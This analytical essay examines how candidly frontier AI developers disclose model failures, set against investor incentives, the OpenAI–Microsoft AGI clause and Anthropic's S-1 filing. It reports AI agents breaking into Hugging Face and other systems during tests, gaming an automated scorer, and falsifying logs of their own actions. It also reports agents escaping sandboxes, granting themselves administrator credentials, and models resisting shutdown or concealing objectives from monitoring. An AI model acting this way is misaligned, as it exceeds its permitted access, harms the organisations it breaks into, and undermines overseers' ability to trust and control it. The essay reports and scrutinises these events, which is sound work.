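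### The AGI clause

For nearly seven years, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft tied money directly to a capability claim. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the idea to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

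OpenAI's charter defines AGI too vaguely to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. A system that did most human work would fail this test if competition kept prices low, while one that earned enough from advertising might pass. The reported test also had no safety requirement.

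OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms of their agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, according to Microsoft (2025). Verification would end OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service. Microsoft would keep its rights to the models until 2032, including any that came after AGI.

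Each company therefore had a financial interest in the panel's answer. If OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of $50 billion in annual revenue, verification a year earlier would save OpenAI $10 billion. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so it would recover roughly $2.7 billion of that as a shareholder and lose the other $7.3 billion. OpenAI would have had a reason to play down its models' failures to the panel, and Microsoft would have had a reason to point them out. Few other arrangements have given a well-informed company such an incentive to challenge a developer's capability claims.

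This arrangement lasted six months. Under an agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI pays a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* gives the same terms. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer had any effect. Declaring AGI would no longer free OpenAI from these payments, though it could still impress investors and customers.

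### How these companies differ from TuSimple

When TuSimple went public, its valuation was about 1,400 times its revenue for that year. Anthropic's multiple of 32 is high for a large company, but its business is different because customers were paying for models they could already use. Its annualized revenue grew from $87 million in January 2024 to $47 billion in May 2026, according to Futurum Group. Customers probably would not have spent so much if the developers' capability claims had been mostly empty.

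Anthropic is also close to breaking even. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment caused by the rise in its own valuation. Its operating loss was $693 million. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion next year. A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it isn't about to run out of cash.

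Anthropic and OpenAI still have promises to meet, despite their large revenues. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly 12 years of revenue at the current rate. Its present business can't cover that, so it has to keep growing or keep raising money. OpenAI is trying to raise money now and plans to go public in 2027. Both companies therefore have the motive described earlier to hold back bad news until after they sell shares.

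### What bad news would still move the price

Evidence that a model is less useful than customers hoped can clearly lower the share prices of AI-related companies. After reports on December 4 that OpenAI's revenue was flat, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell 12%. Nvidia fell 8%, although its chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. Neither the revenue reports nor the hearing concerned safety.

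Some safety failures could reduce current sales as well as p. For example, businesses might stop trusting an AI agent with unsupervised work if it deleted a company's files or invented the results of an analysis. Mistakes or sabotage by a model doing AI research would be worse for Anthropic, because they would cast doubt on its plan to use models to build better ones. The hypothesis predicts that companies will be least candid about these kinds of failures.

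News of a dangerous capability may not lower a developer's share price, and may even raise it. Anthropic's shares reached their record high on December 3, while US agencies were telling the public that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. Several other things could have moved the shares that day, so this is weak evidence that investors like such news, but they evidently didn't rush to sell. They might react differently if a dangerous capability led the US to restrict sales again, as it did in June.

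A company's response to a safety problem can also cost it money. Axios suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a wider public purpose. These investors may worry less about a failed safety test than about managers postponing a profitable model because of it.

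## What have frontier AI developers disclosed when their models failed?

Much of what outsiders know about failures of frontier models comes from documents that developers publish routinely. Developers normally publish a system card with a new model, and Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months under its own safety policy. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) from August considers three dangers: models that act against their developers' intentions (misalignment), models that automate AI research, and models that help people make chemical or biological weapons. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models may be better at acting covertly, or at recognizing tests, than Anthropic believes.

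Some of Anthropic's August report is embarrassing for the company. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for disclosing alarming details when it didn't have to. For example, it had trained on misaligned behavior during a production training run, and had once left AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering either mistake.

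System cards leave a large gap because companies usually write them only for models they release. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident described below.

### Late and missing system cards in 2025

In 2025 several developers released a model first and its safety documentation later, or never. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

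These lapses don't closely match how much each company's valuation depends on promised capabilities. Alphabet's depends on them much less than OpenAI's does, but Google was late too. Rushing to beat competitors to a release could explain all three cases, whatever investors were paying for.

Two sets of grades from December 2025 compare the companies more broadly. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. The researchers had changed some of the criteria and added companies, so transparency may have declined less than the scores suggest. Many of the points are also for things like training data disclosure, which have little to do with safety failures. The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic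 and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. Both indices were published before the incidents of 2026, which were a harder test of the companies' candor.

### When OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but said the company didn't know which model the agents used.

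Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June 27 alert, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports the July 17 contact.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't |
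| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the message board. They decide not to stop the tests |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage. The leaders handling it don't know how agents are using the message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
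| July 19 | Another alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects them to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

OpenAI disclosed its role about a day after discovering it. The July 17 message suggests that it didn't know before then, since a company hiding its role would have had little reason to ask. Its main failure was not recognizing the problem earlier. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company later said the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

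For seven weeks, OpenAI employees had the pieces of a result between them but hadn't put them together. The disclosure models don't cover this case, because in them a company either has a result or doesn't. Weak monitoring leaves a company with less to disclose, even if no one decides to hide anything.

OpenAI's acknowledgement appears to have been voluntary. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that state laws arguably didn't require a report, and OpenAI, as a private company, had no securities filings to update. But OpenAI would have struggled to keep the incident secret, because Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement and had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done if nobody had noticed.

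A second disclosure that week is slightly better evidence of openness. On July 20, OpenAI described a separate incident in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### What OpenAI said, and when

In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" and promised a technical report in the coming weeks. OpenAI didn't say what data the agents had reached or how long they had access, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out. It said the incident showed that its models' hacking abilities applied in the real world, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to those models. This fits the theory that frightening news can also serve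 as advertising.

A week later, OpenAI added seven bullet points, while Hugging Face published a 23-page account. Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that outsiders still didn't know when OpenAI had realized its models were responsible.

On July 28, OpenAI said that no model "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face, which was reassuring to anyone waiting for Astra, its next major model. In late August, OpenAI disclosed that another internal model, from the same family as Astra, had created an administrator credential for itself in OpenAI's own systems on July 19. Both statements can be true, because the first covered only Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't said when it learned of the July 19 incident, but if it already knew on July 28, its statement that day was close to a half-truth.

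OpenAI staff gave more details at a security conference on August 5, and the company published the promised report on August 26, five weeks after its first statement. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the security company CrowdStrike among the outside advisers that helped check its findings. The report is much less flattering than the July statement. OpenAI admitted that it had missed early signals and that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their environment. Its agents had also read 956 passwords and other secrets stored in its own systems.

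OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused some training of models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Both facts were probably unwelcome to investors in a company that depends on staying ahead. Forlini found one notable omission, the exact instructions researchers had given the agents. Without them, outsiders can't judge how far OpenAI had pushed its models toward reckless behavior. OpenAI didn't respond when she asked about them.

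OpenAI described its models' impressive abilities when public attention was greatest, and its own missed warnings five weeks later. That order suited the company, but five weeks is a reasonable time for investigating an incident on this scale, so the delay doesn't show that OpenAI was managing the news.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

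Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also gave a more troubling account of the motive than OpenAI, which had said in July that the models were looking for solutions to the test. In their account, the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and small falsifications had succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked.

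An agent that falsifies its records is harder to trust with unsupervised work than one that looks up an answer, so this finding bears more directly on what OpenAI sells. The finding relied on more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI shared with Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment from the company. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but Wijk and colleagues reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

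OpenAI had more influence over the investigation's scope. The investigation mostly covered July 7–13, and its terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. Wijk and colleagues therefore couldn't check the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed in May and June, which reflect worst on its management.

By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI's openness may not have caused this, since Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, but another developer's lawyers could still conclude that openness invites legal action. In September, OpenAI confirmed another incident after an outside report described agents taking over a little-known German wiki to exchange messages, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

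### Anthropic's incident reports

Anthropic began searching for similar failures two days after OpenAI's acknowledgement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found. Claude models had reached the internet during tests that should have had no internet access, and had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic identified the incidents on July 24, contacted the organizations on July 27 and published its report on July 30.

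Anthropic was responding to events outside the company in at least three of its four reports.

| Published | Subject | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Three break-ins during tests | OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 |
| September 9 | A fourth break-in, and a deeper analysis of the first three | Anthropic's preparation of transcripts for METR |
| October 9 | Unintended actions on websites, some of them run by US government agencies | Anthropic's promise in September to publish such findings regularly |
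| October 23 | A model's unauthorized actions in a British government test | The testers' own report on August 4 |

The July report is still the strongest evidence here that a developer will volunteer bad news. The two organizations Anthropic had reached hadn't detected the break-ins, so the chance of discovery was low. The failures also did little to advertise Claude's abilities, because it had used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. An executive thinking only of the share price might have kept quiet. But once Anthropic had decided to warn the victims, it could no longer count on secrecy.

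Anthropic's first explanation cast less doubt on its models than its later one did. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because its prompts had told the models they were in a simulation. It listed differences from OpenAI's case and noted that its most recent model had stopped when it realized its target was real. TuSimple had also started with the explanation that cast less doubt on its product, blaming its truck's crash on human error.

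Unlike TuSimple, Anthropic corrected itself, saying on September 9 that it should have avoided such strong claims about what its models believed. It now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers reran the most recent model from points in the middle of the incident, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic also admitted that its tests before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe.

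METR may deserve some credit for Anthropic's candor, because a company that expects outsiders to read the evidence has a good reason to correct its own account first. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth break-in, from January. The company noticed the omission while assembling material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

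Anthropic announced its agreement with METR a day after the Financial Times reported that the company had withheld its newest model from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. Anthropic had said in July that it was already discussing a review with METR, so the agreement was not necessarily a response to the bad publicity, though the timing makes it look like one.

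Disclosure took longer in the British case. AISI reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out 80 days later. The delay concealed little, because AISI had already published the basic facts and Anthropic had said in September that it planned to analyze them.

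The October 9 report is the least obviously forced of the four. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins. It had already briefed the White House and the agencies involved, so officials would have known about the cases without the report. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) says the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

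On August 31, Anthropic also disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its response had meant pausing some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also been checking Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026, it found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

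On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the August report's claim that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

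METR's reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have had an innocent reason for omitting them, such as not showing attackers how to avoid the monitoring. It also had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, which let METR tell the public that the published evidence was too favorable.

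Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written, so their review could identify weak arguments but not failures the company had left out. METR has since gained much better access. Since October 15, a team of six from METR has been able to use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk staff, and Anthropic can't veto the risk analysis the team publishes, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

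The first results of closer access appeared on November 5 in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Investors could have taken that as good news about the models' abilities, so Anthropic had no obvious financial reason to understate it.

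Better access for METR didn't mean the public saw more. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outside reviews also depend on employees feeling free to talk. One of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR.

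### Google, Meta and xAI

Google has opened its internal use of AI to some outside scrutiny. Along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, it took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. xAI didn't take part.

xAI's best-known disclosures concern failures that the public had already seen. In July 2025, after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X, xAI apologized and blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours. Hiding the failure was impossible, so the apology shows little about what xAI would disclose voluntarily.

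In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Meta joined Anthropic in reporting that its models had hacked real systems during tests. Meta's valuation depends less on future AI capabilities than Anthropic's does, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising, but both companies disclosed within weeks of OpenAI. A competitor's disclosure seems to have influenced the timing more than valuation did. After one developer discloses a failure, journalists and regulators ask the others about similar failures, and an admission is less damaging because the company is no longer the only one with the problem.

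Axios named only Anthropic and Meta as having followed OpenAI in disclosing such incidents by late August. Google and xAI may have had no similar incidents, or may not have looked hard enough to find them, so their absence doesn't show that they were hiding any. Anthropic found its first three incidents, which involved six of about 141,000 test runs, only after it searched for them, and a developer that never searches can truthfully say it knows of none.

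### Reasons for withholding details

| What the company withheld | Reason it gave | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software that OpenAI's agents had exploited to reach the internet, until July 28 | The vendor was working on a fix | Security |
| Most transcripts of the break-ins in Anthropic's July report | To protect the affected organizations | Security and privacy |
| The names of the websites in Anthropic's October report | To avoid exposing weaknesses, and because the organizations asked | Security and privacy |
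| Most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment | It "could accelerate other AI developers" | Commercial, and possibly safety |
| The instructions that OpenAI gave its agents | None | Unknown |

Security should justify withholding details only temporarily, and it becomes a less convincing explanation if a company still withholds them long after the flaws are fixed. OpenAI named the software a week after its first statement, and Anthropic released the transcript of its model uploading malicious software to a public site. A victim's wish for privacy can last longer, but it rarely justifies leaving out what the model did.

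Commercial reasons for secrecy last longer and are harder to judge from outside. Anthropic's explanation for the November redactions resembles Tesla's argument that its crash narratives would help competitors, but it is more plausible because methods that speed up AI research are much easier to copy than a description of a collision. Anthropic could also sincerely believe that helping other developers move faster would be dangerous. But the same redactions protect its lead, and much of its valuation depends on that lead. Under the hypothesis, companies would hide evidence that makes investors doubt them, whereas this evidence might have impressed investors.

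No investor rule clearly required OpenAI or Anthropic to publish these incident reports, and both volunteered facts that made their safeguards look weak. But the companies chose when to publish and mostly decided what evidence outsiders could see. When Anthropic's shares began trading, two weeks after METR's November assessment, buyers could read METR's conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them.

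## Did Anthropic's stock market listing change what it says about risk?

People who bought Anthropic's shares in November could read its S-1 as well as its incident reports. The company chose what to put in the incident reports, but the S-1 had to cover everything that SEC rules require, and even an honest mistake in it could be expensive.

### Why an S-1 is riskier to write than a blog post

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in an offering sue over the registration statement, such as an S-1. They must show that it misstated a material fact, or left out one that SEC rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to show intent to deceive or recklessness, and usually don't have to show that they read the document. The company is liable even for an innocent error. Its directors, the executives who signed the statement and the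 banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they show that they took reasonable care. A director therefore has a personal reason to ask about model failures before signing an S-1, even if they never see the company's blog posts before publication.

Damages depend on the offer price. Someone who paid $83 for a share in Anthropic's offering and still owned it when the price fell to $60 could claim at most $23. Someone who paid $119 in December could also claim at most $23, because losses above the offer price don't count. Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, which gets harder once earlier investors start selling theirs.

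These damages roughly cancel the profit from selling shares before disclosing bad news. In the earlier example, the driverless-taxi company sold $50 billion of shares and then disclosed a failure, which moved about $1.5 billion from the new investors to the earlier owners. Under Section 11, the new investors could claim about that much back, but only if they found out that the failure came before the sale. With an even chance of that, the earlier owners would still expect to keep about $750 million. The personal liability of directors and banks may do more than the damages to make a company candid.

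The legal safe harbor for forecasts doesn't cover a company's initial public offering. If Anthropic's S-1 had given a date by which its models would automate research, and the company had missed it, Anthropic couldn't have used the safe harbor as a defense. Courts often excuse forecasts that came with specific warnings, however. The lack of safe harbor may be why Anthropic gave investors no date, while OpenAI, which wasn't selling shares to the public, announced a target of March 2028. Now that Anthropic is listed, it can use the safe harbor for new forecasts.

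These rules encourage companies to warn heavily, because a company faces little legal risk for exaggerating a danger in its risk factors but may have to pay damages for understating one. SEC staff also often ask companies to remove reassuring language from their risk factors. We should therefore expect an S-1 to be gloomier than the same company's blog, even if its managers' views haven't changed.

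Securities law also limits what a company can say elsewhere while it is selling shares. Before filing publicly, it can promote the offering only to large institutions. After filing, it can make written offers only through its prospectus, the part of the S-1 it gives to investors. It can still publish the kind of factual information it regularly gives customers. An incident report fits that exception much better than a prediction about the next model, so the rules wouldn't explain why a company didn't report its failures.

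### From June to November

On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft S-1. The two-paragraph notice gives no price or number of shares. It cites Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering with few details. Reuters reported that the public filing had slipped from early September, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Anthropic filed on October 26, and trading began on November 19.

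Anthropic's safety publications didn't slow down while it prepared the offering. It published all four of its incident reports between the June draft and the October filing, the last one three days before it filed. It published no more in that series in the 27 days between the fourth report and the first day of trading, but this was not unusual, since the earlier gaps were 41, 30 and 14 days. METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting shortly before and shortly after the filing.

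Most of this activity followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, so it doesn't show that the offering made Anthropic more open. But the offering did give Anthropic a reason to publish bad news early, because Section 11 applies to whatever is missing from the registration statement when it takes effect. A failure the company has already described is therefore much less dangerous to it than one that emerges later. The earlier theory predicted that a company would hold back bad news until it had sold its shares. Anthropic didn't hold back these incidents, and strict liability may be part of the reason.

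Anthropic gave a commercial reason for its redactions to METR's November assessment, which came out during the offering. But the listing may also have led Anthropic to withhold impressive research results, if its lawyers worried that publishing them would look like an attempt to promote the shares outside the prospectus.

A company's confidential drafts become public when it files publicly, so researchers can check whether Anthropic's warnings grew stronger or weaker between June and October. The SEC normally releases its comments on the drafts no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which would be mid-December at the earliest for Anthropic. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the drafts, or of Anthropic's safety publications before and during the offering, so there is no good evidence that the listing changed what the company discloses.

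In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, McQue (2026) reports that critics expect being a public company to test Anthropic's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. By early December, Anthropic had been listed for only two weeks.

### What Coxon and Hubinger said

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

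Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes his argument as being that the work is inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it. Researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. Coxon thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. He told the Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios, AI could be out of control by the end of 2027.

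Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

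Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low, citing Anthropic's own risk report. State of AI notes that most headlines left this out. Hubinger was worried about future systems that can improve themselves. His 10% is a personal guess about something that has never happened, and some researchers put the chance near zero. His statement that the company lacks a plan is better evidence, because he leads the team that would be working on one.

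About 100 million people saw Coxon's posts within two days, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he mostly agreed with Coxon, but set out a plan for the company to keep building more powerful models. Amodei also warned that month that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. The limits on promoting shares evidently didn't stop him from talking about the dangers of AI.

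These statements made it harder for Anthropic to write a reassuring S-1. As State of AI pointed out before the filing, an investor could have compared such a document with a public statement by the company's head of alignment science. But a blunt S-1 would have given lawyers, short sellers and hostile politicians an official admission to quote.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). They take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, or about 28%. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that SpaceX's risk factors take up 38 of more than 250 pages, at most 15% of its filing. SpaceX faces many of the same AI risks through xAI, and its rocket business carries more familiar dangers.

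Length is a poor measure of candor, though. In Mills's figures, the risk factors run to 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 for Meta, but few people would say that the difference reflects how dangerous their products are. Anthropic's risk factors also cover compute contracts, data centers, customers and a dispute with the Pentagon, so the word count is weak evidence of how much it disclosed about safety.

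The wording is more informative. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, weaponized it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. It acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

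Anthropic's reliance on its own models makes that last problem worse. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models, and that models may work too fast for human reviewers to keep up. If the models that check other models can also hide their aims, Anthropic could become more confident in its safety even though it has less reason to be.

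The table compares these passages with what Anthropic and its staff said elsewhere.

| Subject | Outside the S-1 | In the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Control of future models | Hubinger said there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures, and alignment may become harder to measure |
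| Competition | Coxon said that companies were racing and "gambling with our lives" | Success depends largely on having the best models, which could conflict with safety practices |
| Break-ins during tests | Anthropic said in September that its models had been reckless, and that its tests had missed misalignment this severe | Four models got into outside systems, but Anthropic found no evidence that they pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight |

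Anthropic was unusually specific about the break-ins. It told investors that in one of them, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and saw someone's personal information. The company disclosed four incidents in a single document, as many as Chincholikar and Chawla found in the filings of 21 listed companies. It had already published all four, so it lost little by repeating them, and leaving them out could have exposed it to a lawsuit.

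Its reassurance about those four incidents is closer to its first explanation in July than to its correction in September. The reassurance doesn't contradict the correction, because a model can recklessly pursue its assigned task without having any other goal. But someone who read only the reassurance would probably think better of the models than someone who had read the September report. The passage about models concealing their objectives partly offsets this.

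Anthropic also said that its models, like others, had shown behavior resembling blackmail, including attempts to resist being shut down. It described this as something that had already happened. The Ninth Circuit's ruling against Facebook gives a company in San Francisco a good legal reason not to present a known event as only a possibility.

### How much are the warnings worth?

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026) calls the disclosures "unusually exhaustive", and Mills calls the S-1 an "unusually candid warning". On this reading, Anthropic told investors what it had been telling everyone else, even though it planned to sell shares. The passages on concealment and measurement support this reading best, because they concern the company's own models and reflect badly on its ability to control them.

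Mowshowitz read the same document and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot". He objected that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. A company can use the passive voice to report that people have a concern without saying whether it shares that concern, whereas Hubinger used "we" when stating a belief.

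State of AI predicted in September that Anthropic would describe catastrophe in terms of business risks, such as regulation, liability and damage to its reputation. Much of the S-1 fits that prediction. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's AI could lead to a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". Nolan quotes another warning, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Both warnings put the loss to shareholders ahead of the harm to everyone else.

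The form accounts for part of this translation, since the SEC asks companies about risks to investors, not deaths among the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects to the form more than to Anthropic's use of it, and thinks AI needs a second prospectus covering harms to the public. But the rules don't fully account for what Mowshowitz complains about, since they didn't prevent Anthropic from using the word "existential" or stating its managers' beliefs more plainly. None of the passages that Mills, Nolan and Ortutay quote gives a probability of extinction or repeats Hubinger's statement that there is no plan.

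Even a frank warning wouldn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. It can tell investors that capabilities may outrun safety measures and then release a model whose capabilities have done so. The warning would also help it in court, because investors couldn't easily claim that it had hidden the danger. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, looks instead at who has the authority to pause a release, and advises investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but would adopt its other proposals for slowing AI development only if the rest of the industry did too.

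The risk factors still have some effect, because Anthropic now has to keep them up to date. If the company left the phrase about existential risk out of its first annual report in 2027, anyone could see the change. The companies that Allmendinger and colleagues studied rarely dropped a warning, so the phrase will probably stay even if Anthropic's views change.

### Do warnings sell shares?

The S-1 also partly supports the rival hypothesis that talk of danger raises a company's value. Anthropic told investors that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract customers, and that a perceived safety lapse could hurt its revenue. Ortutay writes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways the company's main selling point. In their letter to investors, the founders wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", which warns of misuse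 but also promotes the product as powerful.

If customers pay extra for safety, Anthropic has more to lose from a lapse than a competitor that sells only performance. Klein and Leffler thought this kind of premium would keep a seller honest. At Anthropic's current rate of revenue, losing 5% of sales would cost it $3.4 billion a year. But it would lose that revenue only if customers heard about the lapse, so it has a reason both to prevent lapses and to hide them. Warning about AI in general doesn't put that revenue at risk, and may even remind customers why they chose a careful supplier.

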